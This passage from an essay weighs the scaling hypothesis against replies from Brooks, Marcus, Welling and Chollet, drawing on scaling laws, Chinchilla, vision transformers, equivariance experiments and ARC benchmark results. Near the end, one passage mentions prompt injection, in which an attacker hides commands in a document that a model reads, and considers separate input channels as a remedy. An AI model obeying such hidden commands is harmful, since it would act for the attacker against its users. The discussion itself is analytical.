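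That second finding matters for the argument with Brooks, who thought progress depended on unpredictable inventions. Suppose that error falls in proportion to D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of data. A new design that cuts the error by 10% then helps as much as having 2.9 times as much data. The design provides this gain only once, and more data can match it.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, did the same for language models in much more detail. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and in their collection of web pages there were about 1.4 tokens to a word. They fitted three laws for the loss L, each of which holds when the other two factors are not holding the model back:

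L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for N parameters

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for D tokens of data

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 for C petaflop/s-days of compute

Because the exponents are small, returns diminish steeply. Doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by only 5%. But the trend in compute held over eight orders of magnitude, and the researchers saw no sign of it ending.

Two of their other results support the strong version. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Although the models trained only on web pages, their loss on books, Wikipedia and other text improved along with their loss on web pages.

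OpenAI then tested the law on larger models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest of which was GPT-3. The power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with only a slight departure, if any. This is much better evidence than a good fit to old data, because the law came before the results.

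### What a thousand times more compute would buy

GPT-3's compute is easy to check. OpenAI trained all 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, at about six FLOP per parameter per token:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP ≈ 3,640 petaflop/s-days

Branwen puts this into a formula for the trend that Brown and colleagues found:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

For C = 3,640, C^(−0.048) is 0.675, which gives a loss of 1.73. Each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.895, a cut of about 10%.

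| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Loss per token | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 3.5 |

The last column treats the loss as being in nats, which use natural logarithms instead of the base-2 logarithms used for bits. A nat is about 1.44 bits. Branwen overlooks this difference when he concludes that GPT-3 halved the loss of GPT-2, its 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor. He compares GPT-3's loss of 1.73 with a loss of 3.3 for GPT-2, which is the base-2 logarithm of 10 and therefore in bits.

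The 1.73 is probably in nats. Kaplan and colleagues define their loss in nats, and their own law gives 1.76 for GPT-3's compute. GPT-2's loss is 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. If the formula used bits, that loss would correspond to about 0.005 petaflop/s-days, enough to train GPT-2 on fewer than 50 million tokens, which is far too few. In nats, it corresponds to about 10 petaflop/s-days and nearly 100 billion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of that size.

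GPT-3 reduced the loss by about 25%, from 2.3 to 1.73. Branwen asks what abilities another 30% reduction would bring if halving the loss had brought so much. The correct figure of 25% favours his case more, because a thousand times more compute would reduce the loss by 28%, slightly more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

Branwen also estimates the compute needed for human-level prediction. If GPT-3's error is about twice a person's, people would be at about 0.86 nats per token, and the formula requires 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to reach that. He calls the extrapolation irresponsible, and the human figure is doubtful because GPT-3 already scores below the 0.7 bits per character that he gives for people in the pretraining argument. Its 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits, or roughly 0.6 bits per character at about 4.3 characters per token. DeepMind's Gopher paper lists similar results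 for GPT-3, with 0.62 bits per byte (about one character of English) on a set of web pages and 0.80 on a set of books.

Yet Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 had difficulty with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. The likely explanation is that a model can match a person's average at predicting text while reasoning less well. Because it has read far more than any person, it can better predict names, quotations and stock phrases, which makes up for its mistakes in reasoning. Branwen's conclusion requires a model to predict as well as a person on every piece of text, which is much harder than matching a person's average.

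### Chinchilla and the balance of data and parameters

The laws can also guide how a laboratory allocates its compute. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the same amount can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase should go into size, with parameters (N) growing as C^0.73 and tokens (D) as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a laboratory would make the model about five times larger and use about twice as much text. GPT-3's design followed this advice, with only 1.7 training tokens per parameter.

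In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that earlier advice on dividing compute between model size and training data was wrong. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model and its training text should each be about 3.2 times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks, and also GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia.

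Chinchilla trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 for each parameter. At that ratio, and with training compute estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, GPT-3's compute should have gone into a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Gopher had fallen well off the straight line that fitted smaller models, and in the Gopher paper DeepMind could not tell whether the model was under-trained or the power law was failing. Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest that it was under-trained.

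Later work has mostly upheld the correction, though not the exact ratio. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the study, notes that other groups also found that data and parameters should grow at about the same rate, but that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality data. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again finds that the loss and the best model size approximately follow power laws in ordinary language models.

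This was mostly good news for the scaling hypothesis, because the same compute could produce better models than previously thought. But it was also a reason to be cautious about clean curves, since Kaplan and colleagues' lines were straight over many orders of magnitude, yet the recipe people drew from them led laboratories to train models that were too big for their data.

### Where the lines might end

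Kaplan and colleagues expected their own laws to break down. Their recipe increases training data so slowly as compute grows that a model would eventually run short of data. The loss could then fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), while their compute law predicts C^(−0.05). The two trends meet at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7 nats, though they warned that the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They speculated that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in written language. GPT-3 came very close to that point, and Branwen's figure of 1.24 is far beyond it.

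Chinchilla removes most of this objection. If training data grows as the square root of compute (C), the limit that data places on loss falls as C^(−0.048), almost as fast as the compute scaling law predicts. Whether enough text exists is a separate question.

Some floor must exist all the same, because people do not write predictably. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, builds a floor into the basic law:

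L = L∞ + k × C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the loss that no amount of scale can remove, k is a constant and α sets how quickly the loss falls with scale. Nobody knows L∞ for English, but it must be below 1.5 nats, because the losses in the table's last two rows are lower than that. If it were 1 nat, a fall from 1.73 to 1.24 would eliminate two thirds of the removable loss, and the small percentages in the table would greatly understate the progress.

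No accepted theory explains the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious", and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear. Brooks's warning about the iPod applies to scaling laws too, although his trend ran over time, whereas they relate loss to compute and can stay true even if nobody buys more compute. But without a theory, researchers will learn where a law fails only by training a model whose loss departs from it.

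Brown and colleagues did not think text prediction would be enough, even if the scaling trends continued. Their training objective weighted every word equally, regardless of importance, and they wrote that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits". They suggested adding images, reinforcement learning and objectives learned from people. Amodei and Sutskever, whom Branwen names as believers in the scaling hypothesis, both co-wrote the paper. Branwen's strong version of the hypothesis allows for these additions because it covers all kinds of tasks and data, but it then no longer rests on the pretraining argument alone.

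## The reply that human design still did the work

Sutton and Branwen both credit progress mainly to the growth of computation. Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* on 19 March 2019, six days after Sutton's essay appeared. He granted that Sutton had many good examples, but argued that the winning systems still contained human knowledge, which researchers had only moved to places where it was harder to notice.

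This reply is a serious defense of the people who dismissed general AI. If each new problem needs fresh human ingenuity, the methods are as narrow as the systems they produce, and cheaper computation doesn't change that. The methods are still general, though, if people can design them once and use them for many problems.

### Brooks's charge

Brooks points out that the networks behind image labelling, one of Sutton's cases, were convolutional, and that people designed the convolution. He thought making a network learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture would be "pedantic to the extreme" and would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Researchers have since tested that prediction.

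His second point is that the networks lacked colour constancy, the ability to recognise an object's colour as the same under different lighting. People know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. According to Brooks, a network trained for self-driving cars had not learned this, which is why it classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The link between an object's colour and the colour of its pixels is complicated, and he thought tens of millions of training images were too few to teach it.

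The example is weaker than it looks. Researchers had calculated where to stick the tape to fool that network. Their success shows that the network didn't recognise stop signs the way people do, but it doesn't show that colour was the problem. Brooks cites no test of a network with colour constancy built in.

Brooks argues that curing such faults with larger training sets, as a defender of Sutton might propose, would still take human work. People have to collect and label the images, and labelling an image puts knowledge into the system just as surely as building in a colour-processing stage does. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that the human work has gone. He adds that people still had to design network layouts and training regimes afresh for most problems, as in 2017. Special-purpose chips for running trained networks added to the work, since engineers had to fit each chip to one network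 structure and would need new hardware for new problems.

Brooks also objected that a network can need billions of examples to learn what people can learn from a handful, so "something is missing". He added that only very large companies could pay for the largest training runs, which shut out individuals and even large university departments. Separately, he doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper. He concluded that researchers should count everything a solution requires, and that every solution so far had required a great deal of human ingenuity.

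This reply has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that people designed part of every successful system. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a blog post from four days later, summarises Brooks as saying that search and learning need so much ingenuity to succeed that nobody is ever really talking about pure search and learning. Sutton can accept this, since his own essay mentions convolution. The strong reading is that the human work each problem takes has changed form but has not shrunk. Sutton has to deny this claim, and it is the only one of the two that helps the skeptics.

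### What AlphaZero had built in

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had made a similar case a year before Sutton's essay. DeepMind had announced that AlphaGo Zero learned Go "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, asked what a blank slate would have to be. He writes

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate *r* and *k* are zero, and *a* is some minimal rule for adjusting weights.

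DeepMind's programs had much more than that. The programmers wrote the tree search, supplied the rules and the shape of the board, and chose convolutional layers because many patterns of stones mean much the same wherever they occur. AlphaGo Zero also had a procedure that exploited the symmetry of Go, in which a position is equivalent after a rotation or a reflection. Chess lacks this symmetry, and DeepMind left the procedure out of AlphaZero's chess runs. Marcus counts that choice as human knowledge about the two games. But AlphaZero also learned Go without the procedure, so at least this piece of knowledge was unnecessary.

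Marcus's most interesting argument compares these programs with DeepMind's 2015 system for Atari games. That system received the screen's pixels, the score and the possible joystick and fire-button moves, but it had no rules and no tree search. Marcus assumes that it could not have reached the top level in Go without changes, and infers that AlphaGo Zero did better partly because of its extra structure. The assumption is plausible, but he had no experiment to cite, only a suspicion that DeepMind had tried the unchanged system on Go, failed and not reported it.

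Like Brooks before him, Marcus stresses that such programs could not adapt to a small change in the game, such as a different board size. He blames the built-in parts, which limited each program to one game.

From this Marcus predicts that different kinds of task will need their own built-in machinery: tree search for board games, operations on syntactic trees for language, geometric primitives for three-dimensional scenes, and a theory of mind (an ability to reason about what others think and want) for games such as Diplomacy that depend on coalitions. In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, he listed ten things that an AI system might need from the start, including representations of objects, a distinction between a kind of thing and a particular instance of it, causality, continuity in space and time, and a capacity to weigh costs against benefits. LeCun said that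 none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus notes that LeCun's own early work on convolution assumed that networks generalise well only if designers build in some knowledge of the task.

At least two of Marcus's expectations have held up poorly. He wrote that a DeepMind system covering both board games and Atari would probably need more built-in machinery than the separate systems for each. MuZero later covered both, including 57 Atari games by Nielsen's count. It kept AlphaZero's tree search but looked ahead using a learned model of the game instead of the rules. Two years after Marcus's paper, GPT-3 could translate and answer questions even though its transformer had no built-in operations on syntactic trees.

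Marcus thought it indisputable that DeepMind had removed less human knowledge than it claimed. He called his other argument, that AI needs more innate structure, weaker because nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across many tasks.

### Welling on data

Max Welling held a research chair in machine learning at the University of Amsterdam and was a vice president at the chip company Qualcomm. He wrote an essay in reply to Sutton in April 2019 and later discussed the relative importance of models, data and compute on the podcast TWIML AI. His main point was that the value of built-in knowledge depends on how much data there is.

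The reasoning rests on the standard statistical trade-off between bias and variance. A model built on an assumption that isn't quite true makes the same systematic error however much data it is trained on. A model that assumes very little can instead fit accidents in its training examples. More data reduces only the second kind of error, so designers need human knowledge to fill the gaps unless they have enough data to leave most things to learning. Welling therefore expected systems without structure to fail where data is scarce and in situations unlike those they trained on.

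This is more useful than either Sutton's claim or Brooks's, because it predicts that a structured design will win on small training sets and lose on large ones. The exception is an assumption that is exactly true, which causes no systematic error, so more data gives no reason to drop it.

### Computing power in five fields

Thompson and colleagues made the broadest measurement. Their results for chess and Go support Sutton to different degrees. They also asked the same question about three subjects of more economic importance.

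| Field | Data points | Gain that goes with ten times the computing power | Share of variation that computing power accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 for each day | about a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
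| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In all five, steady gains needed exponential growth in computing power. The error of three-day temperature forecasts from NOAA, the US weather agency, fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. NOAA's computing power grew by about 51% a year, which amounts to roughly eight tenfold increases over those 45 years. If each one cut the error by a third of a degree, together they would account for nearly the whole fall.

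The protein folding and oil rows deserve little weight. Thompson and colleagues read around 200 papers on protein folding and found usable figures for computing power in five, two of which described versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold with quite different designs. For oil, they planned to study four companies but ended up with one. They had too few data points for ExxonMobil and Total, and they distrusted Chevron's data because its success rate jumped between 0 and 100% from year to year.

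Even the weather result, which is solid, has less bearing on Brooks's charge than it seems to. A weather model of this kind consists largely of human knowledge. It divides the atmosphere into blocks and applies equations from physics to each, and oil-exploration programs likewise solve wave equations for sound travelling through rock. Extra computing power is used for smaller blocks or more repetitions. A statistical fit can only pick up differences between systems, so it can't show the equations as a cause of progress when every system in the comparison has them. A field can therefore owe most of its recent progress to computation and still depend entirely on human design, as Brooks would expect. This is awkward for Sutton, although he was writing about AI, where nobody has equations for recognising a face.

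To find out whether a piece of structure was necessary, researchers have to train systems with and without it and see how the difference changes with scale.

### Images without convolution

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google did this for the structure that Brooks named first. They gave images to a transformer, which others had invented for translation. They cut each picture into patches and treated the patches like words in a sentence. A picture 224 pixels square, for example, became a sequence of 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

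A convolutional unit takes in only a small window, whereas in a transformer any patch can draw on any other from the first layer. The network starts with no information about which patches are neighbours. It has an adjustable set of numbers for each position in the sequence and must learn the picture's layout from examples. After training, these position numbers were similar for patches close together and for patches in the same row or column. Replacing them with hand-designed ones that gave the two-dimensional layout in advance brought no significant improvement. Human knowledge about images entered only in cutting up the picture and in adjusting the position numbers when the picture's size changed.

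Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on three collections of labelled photographs: ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, a larger set with 14 million, and a private Google collection with 303 million. On ImageNet the transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, but on the largest set they scored higher. The researchers also compared a small transformer with a convolutional network of about the same speed on parts of the Google collection. The transformer did much worse with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. Welling's argument predicts this crossover. Convolution assumes that what matters in a picture is mostly local, which is nearly true, but with enough images a network does better by learning from them where that assumption fails.

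Brooks had expected learning to require many orders of magnitude more computation. On the Google collection, the transformers needed only a quarter to half as much compute as convolutional networks for the same performance. The best transformer scored 88.55% on ImageNet after 2,500 core-days on Google's chips, while the leading convolutional network had reached about the same score after 12,300. Those two models also differed in how they were trained, so the team ran the controlled comparison that produced the first figure. Combining the two designs helped when models were trained with little compute, but the advantage vanished as the models grew.

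Nielsen had written that people occasionally tried very generic networks on images, with results that seemed like "stunts". That description no longer fit once such networks were trained on 300 million images.

Brooks's point about labels held up better. All three collections had human categories attached, 18,000 of them in Google's case. When the team trained a smaller transformer to predict missing patches, using labels only for a final adjustment, it reached 79.9% on ImageNet. That was two points better than training from scratch, but four points worse than pretraining on labelled images. Removing convolution therefore moved part of the burden to a much larger labelled data set, as Brooks had said it would. A group with a million images and no access to Google's collection would still have been better off with convolution in 2020.

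### Symmetry that is exactly true

Convolution is a convenient approximation, but the laws of motion are exactly the same whichever way you turn the scene, and experiments that involve those laws give different results from those with convolution.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, studied a network's ability to predict how solid objects move and collide. The input was the shape and position of between three and ten objects at two moments, and the network had to predict their positions at the next. A network *f* is equivariant to a symmetry if transforming the input by *g* transforms the output in the same way:

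f(g · x) = g · f(x)

If you rotate the scene by 90 degrees, an equivariant network's prediction rotates by exactly 90 degrees. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples and will get it only approximately right.

They trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one with between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and fitted a scaling law to each. With the best choice of model size for each budget *C*, the errors were

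L = 1.03 × C^(−0.268) for the ordinary transformer

L = 0.14 × C^(−0.236) for the equivariant transformer

At 10¹⁸ FLOP the formulas give an error of about 15 millionths for the ordinary transformer and 8 millionths for the equivariant one, so the symmetry roughly halves the error. The ordinary transformer would need about twelve times the compute to match that, but the equivariant one could be given twelve times the compute too. Brehmer and colleagues found an advantage at every budget they tried, and no sign of the plateau that Sutton says built-in knowledge always reaches.

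The formulas give some hint that the ordinary transformer might eventually catch up. Its exponent is slightly larger, so the gap narrows from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and if both lines continued they would meet at around 10²⁷ FLOP. I would not rely on this, because the margins of error on the two exponents overlap almost completely, but nothing in the experiment rules it out. The largest language models of the time used around 10²⁵ FLOP, a million times more than the largest run in the experiment.

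Brehmer and colleagues' comparison has other limits. They used theoretical operation counts, but two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time, partly because the equivariant network made poorer use of the chips. That difference could cancel most of a twelvefold advantage. They tested only one task, using an equivariant network they had designed the year before. The "ordinary" transformer also had structure designed into it. The team built into both networks the knowledge that solid objects keep their shape, which improved the results substantially, and restricted half of each network's attention to parts of the same object. Networks designed for this particular problem still did better than both.

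They also varied the amount of data at a fixed budget. With little data, the equivariant network was far ahead, but the ordinary transformer caught up when the researchers showed it randomly rotated and shifted copies of its training examples thousands of times over. This technique, data augmentation, is a clear case of what Brooks described, because somebody still has to know that the problem is symmetrical and now puts that knowledge into the training examples instead of the network's design.

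### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind's AlphaFold programs predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In the exchange Nielsen quotes, Rezende named protein folding among the fields that had progressed quickly by combining learning with knowledge such as symmetries. AlphaFold 2 is an example. The part of the network that placed the amino acids in space treated each one as a small rigid piece with its own position and orientation, and its designers built it so that rotating the whole protein would not affect the calculation.

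AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, dropped built-in rotational symmetry from its final stage, which works directly on the coordinates of atoms. DeepMind instead trained it on randomly rotated examples. According to Brehmer and colleagues, the developers found that equivariant designs offered no benefit. Building in even an exact symmetry can be a disadvantage when it limits the kinds of network that engineers can use. AlphaFold 2's rigid pieces suited amino acids, but AlphaFold 3 also had to handle DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules, and the more specialised design was harder to extend to them.

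Much human design remained. AlphaFold 3 still keeps a record for every pair of units in the molecule and updates these records in threes, because the distances between any three units must form a triangle. It also still uses the sequences of related proteins, though less heavily than AlphaFold 2. Because the two programs differ in many other ways, including what they predict, comparing them does not give a controlled test of symmetry, whereas the experiment on colliding objects does.

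### Whether the charge can be refuted

No result could refute the weak reading of Brooks, so that reading tells us little about whether general AI is far off. Marcus cites David Wolpert's 1996 No Free Lunch theorem, by which no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. An algorithm that does well on real problems must therefore contain assumptions that suit them. People will have chosen those assumptions, or the procedure that found them, so Brooks can point to human design in any system.

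The strong reading can be tested, at least in principle. By Brooks's own standard of total cost, the test would be to add up the hours people spent on network design, data and training for each new problem and see whether the total falls. Neither the experiment on images nor the one on colliding objects counted hours. Still, the result on images is hard to reconcile with the strong reading. In 2015 an image classifier and a translation program had different layouts, each designed by experts. Five years later Google's researchers applied the transformer, an architecture built for translation, to photographs almost unchanged, so the considerable ingenuity that went into designing it did not have to be repeated.

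That also suggests why researchers dropped some human-designed structure and kept the rest. Hand-designed visual features and convolution were approximations, and large training sets showed where they were wrong. AlphaFold 2's rigid pieces were specific to one kind of molecule and got in the way when the task expanded to other kinds. Tree search remained in use from Deep Blue to MuZero because it suits any game of that type. Weather models still used physical equations in 2022, and exact symmetries still help where data or compute is limited. In lattice field theory, Cranmer suspected that learning without these symmetries takes exponentially more data and compute. If so, ordinary growth in computation would not be enough.

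Some researchers expect the remaining human-designed parts to go too. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, a 2026 blog post, reports an argument by Vincent Sitzmann, a computer vision researcher, that vision systems will eventually stop using even the camera's position and orientation and learn their own substitute. The post adds a condition close to Welling's, that computation is not enough without data. This is still a forecast, and sceptics can point to faults that scale has not removed. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* calls current language models a monument to scaling that often works well, but lists problems that nobody knows how to fix. They include false statements, reliance on accidental patterns, and a failure to separate instructions from the rest of the input, which lets an attacker hide commands in a document that the model reads.

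These faults serve the same purpose in the argument as the stop sign did in 2019, and they have the same weakness as evidence. Scale has not fixed them, but that doesn't show that built-in structure would. The mixing of instructions and text is perhaps the fault that built-in structure is most likely to fix, since a designer could try to give the model separate channels for the two. If that worked, Brooks would have another example of human design, but the design would serve every task the model does.

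## The reply that scale buys skill, not generality

Brooks and Marcus looked for the human work inside successful systems. François Chollet (2019), then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task shows very little about intelligence, because anyone with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can "buy" as much skill as they like.

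Chollet can therefore concede far more to the proponents of scaling than Brooks did. He can grant that a single general method produced every skill a model has, and that compute was the main reason it succeeded. He would still deny that having more skills amounts to general intelligence, since each skill may depend on training data the developers supplied for it.

### How to buy a skill

A program could play noughts and crosses without ever losing by looking up the best move for each position in a table, but whoever filled in the table would have done all the thinking. Training data can serve as a less direct version of that table. If a network has practised on enough situations, nearly every new one is close to an old one, and a slightly adjusted old answer will be good enough.

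Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for playing Dota 2. It beat champion players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. His formula uses algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that does a given job. If we leave out his weights for how much each task matters, and his averages over tasks and courses of training, it comes to

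intelligence on a task = G / (P + E)

where each quantity is a fraction of the length of the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard:

- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system already has when training starts.
- E, for experience, is the relevant information that the system meets in training and doesn't yet have. If it fails to retain something, the same information counts again the next time.
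- G, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is missing from the simplest program that handles the training examples. If the test only repeats those examples, G is zero, and no amount of skill counts.

Suppose that the shortest program for playing some game well is 1,000 bits long, and that two learners each start with 100 bits of it, so that P is 0.1. One plays well after 400 bits of useful experience. The other forgets most of what it encounters and needs 4,900 bits to reach the same level. If G is 0.5 for both, the quick learner scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1, and the slow one scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 4.9) = 0.1. The two play equally well, but the quick learner is ten times as intelligent by this measure.

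Nobody can apply the formula directly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given task. Some also doubt the definition itself. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue prompted by *On the Measure of Intelligence*, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it.

### The ARC puzzles

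Chollet's practical substitute for the formula was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles later called ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. For each puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of input and output grids, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new input, getting every square right.

In one puzzle, each input grid contains small coloured shapes, and the rule is to output the shape that appears most often. If a new grid has four blue crosses, two red corners and a green bar, the answer is a blue cross. Most people work this out quickly without being told that the puzzle is about counting.

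Chollet designed the puzzles to make both ways of buying skill useless. Built-in knowledge of chess or French doesn't help, because the puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry, small numbers and the idea that objects persist. Large amounts of data shouldn't help either, because each puzzle has its own rule and only about three examples. He also kept 200 puzzles secret so that developers could not prepare their systems for them.

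He admitted that he had no measure of how much generalisation the puzzles required, and that with only 1,000 of them, some would probably share ideas. Both problems turned out to matter, and he later acknowledged that brute-force enumeration, which tries combinations of simple operations until one fits, could score up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1. A good part of the original test therefore didn't require what he would call intelligence.

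### The record

In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs competitions on the puzzles and tests commercial models. It tests these models on "semi-private" puzzles, which are unpublished but have to pass through the developers' servers, so there is a small risk of leakage. The competition winners in the table were tested on a more closely guarded set.

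| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner (program search) | about 20% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | $26 per task |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, 172 times the compute | 87.5% | $4,560 per task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – |
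| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner (NVARC) | 24% | $0.20 per task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about $20,000 for the run |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 for the run |
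| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | $18,817 for the run |

### What o3 added to the GPT models

Language models grew enormously over four years but made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1. Then OpenAI's o3 solved most of it, as Chollet announced on 20 December 2024 in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. o3 cost $26 a puzzle, about five times as much as a person.

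He attributed the jump to what the model does when someone uses it. A GPT model, he said, stores millions of small programs and fetches the one that suits the prompt, so it has nothing to fetch when the task is new. He thought that o3 instead writes out many step-by-step chains of reasoning in ordinary language and uses a language model to guide its search for one that works, though he said he could only speculate about the details. He concluded that "architecture is everything" and that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same result.

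The evidence before o3 does count against any version of the scaling hypothesis that relies on pretraining alone. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that language models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But o3 itself is a strong example of the bitter lesson. Chollet credits its success to search, one of Sutton's two general methods, and its score rose by almost 12 points when OpenAI gave it 172 times more compute.

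However, OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the score came from it. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also a different model from the preview.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but used rules with more steps, so that a puzzle took people about 300 seconds instead of 30. Chollet had said o3 might score under 30% on it even with a lot of compute, and the released version of o3 scored 3.0%.

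NVIDIA's NVARC team won the 2025 competition with a model of 4 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 had. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that it cost only $0.20 a task to run. A small system beat models that cost far more to build, which seems to support Chollet. But the team trained it on artificial puzzles they had generated, which is close to what he means by buying skill, and continued training it on each test puzzle's examples.

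Other successful entries that year relied on what the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) calls refinement loops, in which a program proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and tries again until it fits. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%, and that month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third test replaced static puzzles with 135 small games. Each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press one of a few keys or select a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to win, over a series of increasingly hard levels.

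The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who were also new to the game:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If people typically need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize caps the ratio at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the average. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score, so a model that finished only the tutorial level of every game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50%, so it mostly failed even the tutorials.

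ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that some people can solve each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two finished it without help. The human baseline for each level comes from the people who completed it, so the model is compared with a somewhat selected group.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models noticed what an action did but did not infer a general rule from it, and that they sometimes finished a level without learning how the game worked. They also mistook games for others in their training data. A system that fetches stored programs would be expected to make this last error. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. A few months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, at a cost of nearly $20,000. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that score a "scandalously high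 grade" by the standards of its rivals.

### Why Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model loses its hidden reasoning after every turn and keeps only the notes it chose to write in its visible replies. OpenAI objected to this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after retesting GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning retained.

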